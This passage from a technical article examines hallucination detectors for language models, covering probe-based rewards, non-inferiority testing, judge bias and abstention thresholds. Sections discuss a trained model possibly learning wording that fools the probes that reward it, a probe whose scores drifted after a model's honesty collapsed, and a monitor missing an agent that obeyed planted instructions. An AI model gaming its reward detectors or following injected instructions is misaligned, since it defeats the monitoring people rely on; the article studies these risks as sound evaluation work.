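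Smaller label sets may be enough for some tasks. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of a linear probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model that judges responses to science questions. The probe's macro-F1 (a score combining precision and recall, averaged over the classes) was 0.805 with 100 training questions and 0.834 with 1,000. Judging a correction to an obscure fact may well be harder.

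Having Gemma grade its own corrections works badly, though it would avoid the need for labels. Prasad and colleagues had the original model write 256 passages for each flagged claim and compared two ways of picking the best one. Passages picked by the probes resolved 34% of the detected errors, and those picked using Gemma's grades resolved 22%, compared with 17% for a single passage without selection. When they trained a model on Gemma's grades in an earlier version of the project, it hallucinated more than before.

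### Whether the probes still work after training

A model trained on a detector's score may learn to produce better scores without improving, which may make the score inaccurate. Prasad and colleagues argue that this did not happen. Evaluations by Gemini, which was not used to compute the rewards, showed the model fixing more errors as training went on, through the last step. A model that had learned only to improve its probe scores would not have shown this improvement.

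The researchers also tested the reward probes on the trained model's own hidden states instead of the frozen copy's. The probes chose the best of 32 passages for each flagged claim, and the chosen passages resolved about 55% of the detected errors with either model. A developer can therefore discard the copy after training to save memory.

Picking the best of 32 passages depends only on the order of their scores, but a system with a fixed threshold also needs the scores to stay on the same scale. Reinforcement learning can shift them even when the probe plays no part in the reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a probe that estimates whether a problem's answer can be derived from the information given. The researchers fitted it to a model before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged afterwards. In ten runs in which the model's honesty collapsed, the AUC was still between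 0.92 and 0.99. But the average score for underivable problems had risen to between 2 and 13, and the probe classifies anything above zero as derivable, so at its original threshold it would have missed many of these problems.

Prasad and colleagues' monitor did better at a fixed threshold of 0.7, catching 62% of the original model's unsupported claims and 61% of the trained model's. With passages inserted, the figure fell from 62% to 56%, perhaps because the remaining errors were harder to detect. However, the monitor only selected which claims the model had to reconsider, and its score was never part of the reward. Its performance after training is therefore weak evidence of how well a probe would work if the model were trained on the probe's score.

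The frozen copy stops the model from earning rewards by altering the hidden states that the probes read, but the model can still find wording that leads probes on the copy to give a bad correction a good score. Prasad and colleagues say this might become a problem with further training. Their evidence comes from one 12-billion-parameter model trained for 360 steps.

### Faithfulness and writing quality together

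Rewarding a model for avoiding hallucinations can make its writing worse, and rewarding it for good writing can make it hallucinate more. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *HARPO*. Their detector is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads the generated text instead of the generator's hidden states and marks passages that the source doesn't support. The same model judges writing quality. They trained another copy of Qwen3-4B on four combinations of these rewards.

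| Training reward | Hallucinated summaries | Hallucinated answers | Creative writing score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.3% | 3.3% | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Hallucination only | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Writing only | 24.3% | 2.7% | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Average of the two | 3.7% | 0.9% | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 1.0% | 27.5 | 12.4 |

The two scores come from Arena-Hard-v2.0, a later version of the set of requests that Obeso and colleagues used for their win rates. Training against hallucination alone almost halved both scores and made the responses shorter. Training for writing alone more than tripled the hallucination rate in summaries. A falling hallucination rate therefore doesn't show that a model has improved overall, and *RAGognizer* reports no comparable measure of writing alongside its hallucination rate.

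HARPO adds the writing reward only if the detector finds nothing wrong with the response. Suppose the detector flags a tenth of a response, which gives it a hallucination reward of −0.1, and the writing reward runs from 0 to 1. If training uses the average of the two rewards, the response earns −0.05 if badly written and 0.45 if well written, so the model can raise its reward by polishing a false statement. Under HARPO, the response earns −0.1 however well it is written.

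HARPO also changes the mix of prompts during training, from 95% creative writing at the start to 5% at the end. The rest are summaries and questions with a source. This order may matter as much as the reward. When Yu and colleagues kept the mix constant, the hallucination rate in summaries was 4.1%, no better than with the averaged reward. When they reversed the order, the rate was 9.6%, worse than for the original model, though the creative-writing score reached 34.3.

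The hallucination rates need more caution than the writing scores because the same detector supplied the reward and measured the result. On summaries with human labels, it found only 61% of those that contained hallucinations. A summary with an error it misses gets the full reward during training and counts as clean in the test. Flagged summaries fell from 61 of 831 (7.3%) to nine (1.1%), but some of that drop could come from errors the detector misses, a weakness Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They also ran each experiment only once, so small differences between the methods may be chance. All five models they tested, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, did better on all four measures after HARPO training, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one run. Establishing how far the hallucination rates fell would require a different grader, preferably people checking the summaries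 against their sources.

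## Testing whether the model got worse

A developer who has changed a generator's weights, whether to help a detector or to train on its score, needs to know that users won't get worse answers. "No significant difference" doesn't establish this, because a small enough test would produce that result for almost any two models. With 100 judged comparisons, the 95% interval around a 50% win rate runs from about 40% to 60%.

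A *non-inferiority test* is stricter. The developer chooses the largest loss they would accept, called the margin, and the changed model passes only if the results rule out a larger loss. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) formalizes this by starting from the assumption that the model is unacceptably worse, or d ≤ −Δ, where d is the changed model's score minus the original's and Δ is the margin. The model passes if the data contradict this assumption. In practice, the developer checks that the lower end of the 95% interval for d is above −Δ. With a margin of two points, an interval from −1.5 to +0.5 passes, but an interval from −3 to +1 fails, even though it includes zero.

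### Fixing the margin

The developer has to choose the margin before seeing any results, to avoid picking one that the model happens to meet. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), which compares compressed coding models, discloses that its three-point margin was chosen after the results were in. Two of the model sizes narrowly failed the test, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against the usual limit of 0.05, and would have passed with a slightly wider margin.

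*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of two points, fixed in advance, because its tests on 2,000 items couldn't reliably detect a smaller difference. It recommends a smaller margin where mistakes have serious consequences.

The margin for an adapted probe should also depend on how much the adapters improve detection. On LongFact, they raised the smaller Llama's recall from 59% to 68%. If 30 of every 100 answers are wrong and the same rates apply, the adapted probe flags about three more errors per 100 answers than a frozen one. A two-point fall in accuracy adds two wrong answers per 100, which offsets most of that gain. A margin of one point or less would make more sense, but it requires a much larger test.

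### Testing the original model first

Before testing the changed model, the developer should run every test on the original and compare the scores with published ones. Prasad and colleagues found that their trained Gemma scored 23.0% on MATH and the original scored 23.3%, and they count MATH among the benchmarks on which training changed little. But the published score for the original is 83.8%. They suggest that differences in prompting, answer extraction and scoring may explain why they measured a lower score for the original.

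A test that fails to count most correct answers will also show only a small part of any loss in accuracy. If the software gave credit for only 28% of the correct answers, a fall in true accuracy from 84% to 74% would appear as a fall from 23.3% to about 20.5%. Measured scores were also far below published ones for grade-school mathematics (72.3% measured, 94.4% published) and for BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (55.4% measured, 85.7% published).

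The score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 26.3% to 27.3%, a difference of two questions out of 198. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the score had almost no room to fall.

Four of the benchmarks have published scores, and the software came close to reproducing only the one for MMLU, measuring 69.2% compared with the published 71.9%. MMLU is also the one where the trained model clearly did worse, scoring 67.2%. If Prasad and colleagues used all 14,042 questions in the full test, the 95% interval for the drop is 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it, even after allowing for the ten benchmarks they ran. The trained model may have lost knowledge, or it may have started phrasing its answers in ways that the extraction software handles badly. Reading the answers that changed from right to wrong would show which.

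The original model should also be tested more than once, because its score can vary between runs. Ashkboos and colleagues tested the same unmodified Qwen3-8B on GPQA three times and got 48.0%, 56.6% and 53.5%, although the model always chose its most probable token. A developer who had only the 48.0% score might record a small gain for an adapted model that had actually lost four points. On MMLU-Pro, a much larger test, all three scores were between 62.2% and 62.3%.

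Win rates need the same check. The judge can compare two separately generated sets of answers from the original model, and the result should be close to 50%. Obeso and colleagues list the original's win rate as 50.0% with an interval of zero width, so they evidently assumed this figure rather than measuring it.

### Comparing the models question by question

Both models should answer the same questions, and the developer should keep the result for each question as well as the totals. Most questions are easy or hard for both models, and only those on which the results differ carry information about the change. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives the formula. If b questions go from right to wrong after fine-tuning and c go from wrong to right, out of n, then

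change = (c − b)/n

standard error = √[(b + c) − (c − b)²/n] / n

Suppose the original model gets 1,400 of 2,000 questions right. After fine-tuning, the model gets 120 of those wrong and 80 others right, a net loss of two percentage points. Pairing the two models' results on each question gives a standard error of 0.7 points and a 95% interval for the loss of 0.6 to 3.4 points. With only the two totals, the standard error would be 1.5 points and the interval would include zero. In the fine-tuning experiments that the formula comes from, pairing reduced standard errors to between 18% and 91% of their unpaired size.

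The number of questions to test follows from the size of the loss that matters:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · v / d²

Here d is the true loss as a fraction, and v is the variance of the result for one item. The 1.96 is for a 95% interval, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the loss. For a judge's choice between two nearly equal models, v is 0.25. For a paired benchmark, v is roughly the share of questions whose result changes, assumed to be 10% in the table below. The last column is for an original accuracy of 70%.

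| True loss | Judged comparisons | Benchmark questions, paired | Benchmark questions, totals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 790 | 310 | 1,400 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 2,000 | 8,400 |
| 1 point | 19,600 | 7,800 | 33,300 |

The 4,900 comparisons also give a model that is truly unchanged an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin.

Prasad and colleagues' preference test was much smaller. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 999 pairs of answers and chose the trained model's answer 508 times, or 50.9%. The 95% interval is 47.8% to 54.0%, which doesn't rule out a true win rate of 48%, a two-point loss. A test of this size had about a 24% chance of detecting such a loss. With a 90% interval, the lower end would be 48.2% and the model would narrowly pass with a two-point margin, so the developer should set both the confidence level and the margin before the test.

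The prompts also came from LongFact++, which contains the kind of question used to train the model, and the judge's instructions rewarded accuracy. The trained model makes fewer false claims on these prompts, which could have offset slightly worse writing in the judge's scores. This is a good reason to also test the model on poems, code, long conversations and other tasks unrelated to detection.

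Sample sizes can be misleading when items aren't independent. An average KL divergence over 750 answers may cover hundreds of thousands of tokens, but tokens in the same answer tend to vary together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) therefore calculates its intervals by resampling whole sequences or questions. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, provides free software for this and for the paired tests and sample-size calculations above. Chandrahas also cites earlier work in which correct standard errors were more than three times the usual ones.

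A developer who checks ten benchmarks for a significant drop will sometimes find one by chance alone. The usual remedy is a correction, such as Holm's, that requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. Chandrahas applied such a correction to the published MMLU scores of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant. Those three gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points, on a test with 14,042 questions.

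If the model must pass every benchmark, adding tests makes a good model more likely to fail, though it doesn't make a bad one more likely to pass. An unchanged model with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests will pass all ten only 11% of the time. It is better to test the model thoroughly on two or three main measures and use the rest to look for unexpected damage.

### What each measure catches

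| Measure | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence on held-out prompts | Any shift in word probabilities, even on tasks with no right answer | Whether the shift does harm; rare but large changes |
| Judged win rate | Answers that readers would find less helpful | Convincing errors; small losses, unless the test is large |
| Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks | Lost knowledge and faulty reasoning | Tone, style and the quality of long answers |
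| Refusal rate | Excessive caution | Answers that are vague or full of doubt |
| Claims per answer | Vagueness | Whether the claims are true or useful |
| Length | Padding, repetition and answers that stop early | Almost everything about the content |

KL divergence is the easiest of these to use because it needs no judge or answer key, but the average can hide serious changes. The smaller Llama had an average of 0.0046 when training gave the KL term half the weight. Nearly the same average would result if 999 of every 1,000 tokens didn't change at all and, on the remaining one, the adapted model gave a probability of 1% to a word that the original gave 99%. The divergence for that token would be 4.5, making the average 0.0045. That token could be the "not" in an answer about whether two drugs are safe together. The developer should therefore also check the largest values and read the passages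 where they occur.

Splitting the average by type of text also helps. Prasad and colleagues wanted the model to change mainly where it had been wrong, so they calculated the average separately for supported and unsupported claims. On the original model's answers, it was 0.0127 for supported claims and 0.0166 for unsupported ones. The difference is in the intended direction but modest compared with the variation between answers. They also repeated the measurement on the trained model's answers, which covers text the original model might never have written.

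A refusal test works best on questions that the original model answers correctly, because every new refusal is then a loss. Very hard questions are unsuitable because the model gets too few of them right. Obeso and colleagues report that, without any intervention, the smaller Llama attempted 10% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and answered a fifth of those correctly, or about 2% of the total. The test also needs some unanswerable questions, scored separately, because more refusals on those are an improvement.

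Counting claims can show when a model's answers have become nearly empty. The trained Gemma's count hardly changed. Judging by the variation across the three seeds, the true loss is at most about one claim per answer, or 2%. But counting doesn't show whether the claims are informative or trivial.

Recording answer length is useful mainly because it helps explain the other results. If answers have become 30% shorter, for instance, the hallucination rate may have fallen only because there is less text that could be wrong.

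### Errors made by the judge

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that a language model's verdicts contain both bias and random noise. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured both in 21 judges, including the two that produced the win rates above. On pairs of answers rated by human experts, excluding those the experts called a tie, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human choice 83.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 82.9%.

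Such disagreements make real differences look smaller. If people would prefer the changed model's answer 48% of the time, and the judge randomly reverses 17% of their choices, the changed model wins 0.48 × 0.83 + 0.52 × 0.17, or 48.7%, of comparisons. The two-point drop from an even split looks like 1.3 points, and detecting it takes about 11,300 comparisons instead of 4,900.

GPT-4.1 did worse on answers labelled for objective correctness, agreeing with the label 75.1% of the time. A win rate is therefore a poor way to tell whether a model has started making more mistakes, and it should always be used alongside a benchmark with an answer key.

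Judges may also favour an answer because of its position. The share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 chose the answer in a given position differed from 50% by 5.3 percentage points, enough to hide or create a two-point loss if the changed model's answer always came first. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference was only 0.2 points. Showing every pair in both orders cancels most of this bias, but repeating a comparison in the same order does not. Norman and colleagues found two judges that gave highly repeatable verdicts despite a strong position bias.

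The evidence on length is less clear. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between an answer's length and the verdict for any of their judges, while *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a length bias that differs between model families. A developer can check for this bias by recalculating the win rate using only pairs of answers of similar length.

Random noise in a judge's verdicts is a smaller problem than it first appears. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models judged the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and a typical pair needed 11 repeats for a reliable majority. The paired answers were closely matched and of high quality, much like a model's answers before and after light fine-tuning.

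A developer who only wants an overall win rate doesn't need 11 verdicts per pair, though. At that level of noise, even unlimited repeat verdicts would cut the variance of the win rate by slightly less than half. Doubling the number of prompts cuts it by half, so money is better spent on new prompts until none are left.

Yagubyan also found that the judges often chose a winner between answers they scored nearly the same, so the judge should be able to declare a tie. Rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested, so the developer should choose the wording before the test and keep it the same throughout.

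### Differences between training runs

Obeso and colleagues report win rates with 90% intervals of about two points either way, calculated by resampling the judge's verdicts. These intervals may be somewhat too narrow. They measured KL divergence on 750 prompts from the same set, and if they calculated the win rates on the same 750, one win or loss per prompt would give an interval of three points either way. They may have judged each pair in both orders and resampled the two verdicts as if they were independent, though ties would also narrow the interval.

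The intervals also leave out differences between training runs. At λ = 0.9999, the model adapted with the KL term should match the original, but its win rate is 46.3%, about 2.7 standard errors below 50%. The win rates of the five models with a KL weight of at least 0.50 have a standard deviation of 3.0 points, while the intervals imply an error of about 1.2 points. With language-modelling loss, the standard deviation over the same weights is 1.2 points, no more than expected from resampling.

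Either the weight has a real effect in this range, or the KL runs vary for reasons the intervals don't account for. Obeso and colleagues report only one win rate for each setting, so it is impossible to tell which. If chance explains the whole spread, the 52.8% at λ = 0.50 has a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 59%, and repeating the recipe could produce a model noticeably worse than the original.

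The MMLU result for that model is more reassuring. The model scored 0.3 points higher than the original, and even without pairing, the 95% interval for the change is about −0.8 to +1.4 points, so it would pass a one-point margin on that benchmark. Ashkboos and colleagues trained each of their settings with three random seeds, and in their five best settings, MMLU-Pro scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points. Differences between runs may therefore matter less for large benchmarks than for judged writing, though Ashkboos and colleagues trained their adapters on a different task.

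How many training runs to test depends on the decision. A developer releasing one trained set of adapters needs to test only those weights, because no others will reach users. Someone choosing a regularisation term or a value of λ needs several runs of each setting, since a single good result may not recur. For the smaller Llama, training three models per setting costs little compared with labelling the data.

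## Acting on the detector's score: thresholds, abstention and the break-even point

A generator that passes these tests can still leave users worse off, depending on what the software does when the detector's score is high. In the "I don't know" experiment by Obeso and colleagues, acting on the score eliminated more than half of one model's right answers.

### What the software can do with a flag

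A flagged passage may be wrong, or the flag may be a false alarm, and the result of each possible action depends on which is true.

| Action | If the flagged text is wrong | If it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the text | The user knows to check it | The user wastes time and may trust later marks less |
| Abstain | Silence replaces an error | Silence replaces a right answer |
| Correct it | The user may get the truth, or a second error | The model may replace a truth with an error |
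| Retrieve evidence | A search may supply the right answer | The developer pays for an unnecessary search |
| Pass it to a stronger model | The second answer may be right | The developer pays twice, and the second answer may be wrong |

Marking is the mildest option and suits long answers because it leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. It only helps if users check the marked text. Correction can do more good, but the model Prasad and colleagues trained to correct errors mishandled more than 40% of those their monitor caught.

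Retrieval and stronger models can supply information that the generator lacks. *Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026) gives a formal argument, without measurements, for why this matters. If a detector receives only a reduced view of each task, and a safe case and a dangerous case look identical in that view, it lets both through at the same rate, so no threshold can stop one without stopping the other. A probe has this problem whenever the generator's hidden states are the same for a true date as for an invented one. A search could still tell the two dates apart.

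### When an answer is worth giving

Abstention is the easiest action to analyse, because its result is certain. Let a right answer be worth +1, a wrong answer −c and silence 0. If an answer has a chance q of being right, giving it is worth q − (1 − q)c on average. That is more than zero when

q > c/(1 + c)

When c is 1, a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, so the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. When c is 9, it should answer only if it has at least a 90% chance of being right, and when c is 0, it should always answer.

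The rule goes back to Chow (1957), who worked on machines for reading printed characters and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Later papers use different symbols, which makes their thresholds easy to misread. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets the penalty at 1 for a mistake, 0 for a right answer and c for a rejection, so its threshold is 1 − c. This is the same rule as the one above, where c is instead the penalty for a mistake. With the payoffs above, silence is 1 worse than a right answer and a mistake is 1 + c worse. Rescaling so that a mistake has a penalty of 1 gives silence a penalty of 1/(1 + c), and the threshold is 1 − 1/(1 + c) = c/(1 + c). The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds that the penalty for rejecting must fall between those for a right answer and a mistake, since otherwise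 there is no decision to make.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose putting this rule into exam instructions for language models. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns one and "I don't know" earns none. The penalty is c under another name. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (The paper gives 2 as the penalty for 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

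Most tests set c to zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only partial credit. Abstaining can't raise a system's score on those nine, however many errors the detector prevents. Plain accuracy is therefore the wrong test for a generator and detector together, though it is a fair test of whether adapters have damaged the generator.

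Kalai and colleagues would ideally base the penalty on real harm, but they consider this impractical for a general benchmark because harm depends on the application and its users. A developer with one product can judge the harm more easily. The value of c might be 20 or more for a tool that looks up drug doses and 0.2 for a quiz app. Nobody can measure these values exactly, but a rough range is often enough to make the decision.

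Developers can also train the model to abstain by assigning a reward to each of the same three outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods that do this. TruthRL fixes the penalty at 1, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. With a fixed penalty, each trained model has only one confidence threshold. A detector's threshold is a number in the software, so a developer can change it in a minute or use different values for doctors and patients.

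If the alternative to answering is better than silence and worth v on average, the system should answer only when q exceeds (c + v)/(1 + c). For example, suppose c is 1 and a stronger model would get 80% of the questions right. Its answers are worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. If running it costs the equivalent of 0.1, v is 0.5, and the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The 80% has to be the stronger model's accuracy on flagged questions, which are probably harder than average.

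Qian's version of this rule assigns a fixed penalty to escalating, which makes v negative. He stresses that the threshold must change when the stakes change. He also gives a condition for preferring a narrow model with a detector to a broad model used for everything. The narrow model's advantage on the tasks it handles, minus its losses from false alarms, plus the savings from not running the broad model, must exceed the combined losses from running the detector, escalating, and missing dangerous cases.

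### What abstaining did for five models

Obeso and colleagues ran this experiment on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. They used adapted probes trained with a KL weight of 0.5 and set the score threshold to 0.5.

Without the detector, the 70-billion-parameter Llama attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. Per 100 questions, that makes 21.2 right answers and 54.9 wrong ones. With the detector, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of them right, or 9.6 right answers and 9.5 wrong ones. The two systems score

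without the detector: 21.2 − 54.9c

with the detector: 9.6 − 9.5c

Using the detector loses 11.6 right answers and prevents 45.4 wrong ones, so it improves the score once c exceeds 11.6/45.4, or about 0.26. Above a c of about 1.02, the second score is negative too, and abstaining on every question would be better than using the detector at this threshold.

Both numbers follow from applying Chow's rule to groups of answers. Under the rule, blocking a group makes sense when the fraction of right answers in it is below c/(1 + c). Of the 57 answers that the detector blocked, 20% were right, and c/(1 + c) reaches 20% when c is 0.26. Of the answers it let through, 50.4% were right, and c/(1 + c) reaches 50.4% when c is 1.02.

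Without the detector, the model does more harm than good once c exceeds 0.39. For c between 0.39 and 1.02, the model is worth using on these questions only with the detector. At c = 0.5, for example, the detector raises the score per 100 questions from −6.2 to +4.9.

Obeso and colleagues consider the approach impractical for now because cutting errors meaningfully also blocks about half the right answers. For this model, the detector blocked 55% of the right answers and 83% of the wrong ones. Whether that loss is too great depends on c, and it may be acceptable for a service that would rather say nothing than mislead people. Obeso and colleagues describe the run without monitoring as having a threshold of 1.0, which suggests that the adapters were active in both runs. If so, the comparison measures only the effect of abstaining and leaves out any harm the adapters do.

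Here are the results for all five models, per 100 questions, calculated from the published attempt rates and accuracies.

| Generator | Right, without → with detector | Wrong, without → with detector | Detector pays above c = | Silence is better above c = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 21.2 → 9.6 | 54.9 → 9.5 | 0.26 | 1.02 |
| Llama 8B | 2.0 → 1.1 | 8.1 → 1.1 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.5 → 2.9 | 24.0 → 4.7 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
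| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4 → 2.1 | 54.4 → 7.1 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.4 → 1.3 | 75.0 → 9.9 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Qwen is the weakest of the five. It attempted 79.4% of the questions and got only 5.5% of those right. The detector removed 65 wrong answers and three right ones per 100 questions, which improves the score for any c above 0.05. But because the detector can only remove answers and Qwen had few right ones to keep, 89% of the remaining answers are still wrong, and not answering at all is better once c passes 0.13. At c = 0.5, the detector raises Qwen's score from −33.1 to −3.7, still below the zero it would get by not answering.

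A strong generator has the opposite problem. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark of financial exam questions, includes a test of a detector for questions that lack the context needed to answer them. Answering only the questions that passed the detector raised accuracy from 57.6% to 85.9%, while the share answered fell to 23.7%. These figures look much better than Llama's. Per 100 questions, however, right answers fell from 57.6 to 20.4 and wrong ones from 42.4 to 3.3, so the detector pays only if c exceeds 0.95. Nearly half the answers it blocked were right, compared with a fifth for Llama. (About half the questions in this sample lacked context, roughly twice the share in the full benchmark, so the break-even point for the full benchmark would differ.)

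### Net benefit

Doctors face the same kind of decision when they use a test result to decide who gets a biopsy. Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis for such decisions in 2006. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains the method with prostate cancer. A doctor who would carry out at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold probability of 10%. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so this doctor in effect considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

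Their measure, *net benefit*, counts the cases found and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by those odds:

net benefit = recall × π − false positive rate × (1 − π) × w

Here π is the share of people who have the disease, and w is the odds at the threshold probability. For a detector, a wrong answer corresponds to the disease, and blocking the answer corresponds to the intervention. Blocking is worthwhile when the chance that an answer is wrong exceeds 1/(1 + c), so w is 1/c. The biopsy example corresponds to c = 9.

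Net benefit also makes it easy to compare the detector with blocking everything and blocking nothing. For the larger Llama on SimpleQA, the figures per 100 questions are:

| c | Block nothing | Use the detector | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −12.6 | −51.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 22.2 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 33.8 | 33.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 39.6 | 44.3 |

Net benefit is measured in wrong answers prevented. At c = 0.5, using the detector is as good as removing 22 wrong answers per 100 questions without losing any right ones. Net benefit is the gain in score over the unmonitored model divided by c, so the three options rank in the same order as they did with the earlier scores.

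The method doesn't require an exact c. If a team agrees that its c is between 0.4 and 0.9, this detector is the best of the three options throughout that range. If the range is 0.5 to 3, the team still can't tell whether the detector or silence is better, and it could look for a stricter threshold.

A better AUC doesn't guarantee a better net benefit. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, describes two models for predicting prostate cancer, with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.61. The probabilities from the model with the higher AUC are somewhat miscalibrated, so AUC alone doesn't settle which one to use. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk would be told it is 4% and might refuse a biopsy.

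### Setting the threshold

Hidden-state detectors have this problem too, because Chow's rule needs the probability that an answer is right, and a probe's score only roughly indicates it. If the scores in the SimpleQA experiment had been accurate probabilities of error for whole answers, every answer whose score stayed below 0.5 would have had at least an even chance of being right. Yet only 11% of Qwen's released answers were right. A developer who sets the probe's threshold to 1 − c/(1 + c) could therefore be far off.

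It is safer to collect answers from the actual product, have people or a reliable checker label them, and sort them by score. The developer can then block answers from the highest score down, stopping when the next group is right more often than c/(1 + c). This doesn't require accurate probabilities everywhere. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out, the decision depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls, so an answer well above it is treated the same whether its chance of being right is 88% or 96%.

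*Trust or Abstain?* (2026) gives figures that show this for a system that uses the smaller Llama to answer questions from retrieved documents. A higher threshold makes the system abstain more often. The counts are per 100 questions, calculated from the published results.

| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Share right among the newly blocked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61.2 | 22.8 | – |
| 0.10 | 60.7 | 20.5 | 18% |
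| 0.20 | 59.8 | 18.1 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 58.7 | 15.6 | 30% |

At c = 0.3, an answer needs a 23% chance of being right to be worth giving, so the developer should raise the threshold from 0.05 to 0.10 and stop there. At c = 1, it needs a 50% chance, so even a threshold of 0.30 is too lenient. Overall, 26% of the answers blocked between 0.05 and 0.30 are right, but this average combines a first group that is clearly worth blocking with later ones that may not be.

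*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), which has models question their own answers, also treats the threshold as a setting that depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a referral. On ordinary factual questions, one variant answered 89.5% and got 32.5% of all the questions wrong, while a more cautious variant answered 86.7% and got 30.0% of all the questions wrong. Nearly all the additional answers the cautious variant withheld were wrong, so the change is worthwhile for almost any positive c.

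A very strict threshold can withhold almost every answer. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a calibrated filter with a threshold of 0.85 released answers to only two of 2,000 trivia questions, both correct, and to one of 500 questions from another set, where the answer was wrong. This is the right threshold for a c of 5.7, so the filter may have been working as intended, but a product that answers one question in a thousand is of little use.

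Setting a threshold also requires enough data. Suppose a developer wants to flag at most 5% of right answers and sets the threshold at the highest score in a sample of m right answers. If more than 5% of all right answers score higher, the chance that none of the sample did is less than 0.95 to the power m. This bound first falls below 5% at m = 59, so *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives 59 as the minimum for 95% confidence. A 1% limit requires 299. The sampled answers must be independent, so ten attempts at the same question count as one.

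Even then, the threshold works as intended only if live use resembles the test data. The same paper monitored an agent that had read text containing planted instructions. Thresholds set to raise false alarms in 10% of cases raised them in 18.7% to 20.0% of new cases. One probe had an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instructions.

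### The same detector on a better generator

Long answers contain many claims, and the value of a flag on one of them depends on how often the generator is wrong. Gemma's answers in the experiments of Prasad and colleagues contained about 64 claims each. Suppose a detector with 68% recall and a 10% false positive rate, roughly the adapted probe's figures on LongFact, checks an answer of that length. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is

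precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate]

where π is the share of claims that are wrong.

| Share of claims wrong | Errors caught | False flags | Precision | Blocking flagged claims pays above c = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17.4 | 3.8 | 82% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 8.7 | 5.1 | 63% | 0.59 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 5.8 | 43% | 1.3 |
| 2% | 0.9 | 6.3 | 12% | 7.2 |

The detector is equally good in every row. But if a developer replaces a generator that gets 40% of its claims wrong with one that gets 10% wrong, the detector catches a quarter as many errors per answer, and most of its flags become false alarms. An editor would check about 21 flagged claims with the first generator, most of them real errors, and about 10 with the second.

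A developer with a better generator can make the detector stricter about what it flags. With corrections kept out of the text, Prasad and colleagues' monitor had a recall of 61%, and its precision implies a false positive rate of only about 3%. If the generator got 10% of its claims wrong, those rates would still give a precision of about 71%. The detector would catch 3.9 errors per answer instead of 4.4 and raise 1.6 false alarms instead of 5.8.

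Abstaining from a whole answer because of one flagged claim doesn't work at this length. If false alarms are independent, a detector that blocks no more than 10% of error-free answers with 58 claims each can flag only about one correct claim in 550. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* notes that false alarms that tend to occur together would block fewer answers, since several would fall on the same one. A developer can measure this effect by counting blocked answers. For long answers, marking or correcting single claims is usually better.

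### Choosing between a frozen and an adapted probe

At equal false positive rates, an adapted probe is a better choice than a frozen one if the extra errors it catches are worth more than the quality its adapters cost across all outputs:

s × π × ΔR × v > D

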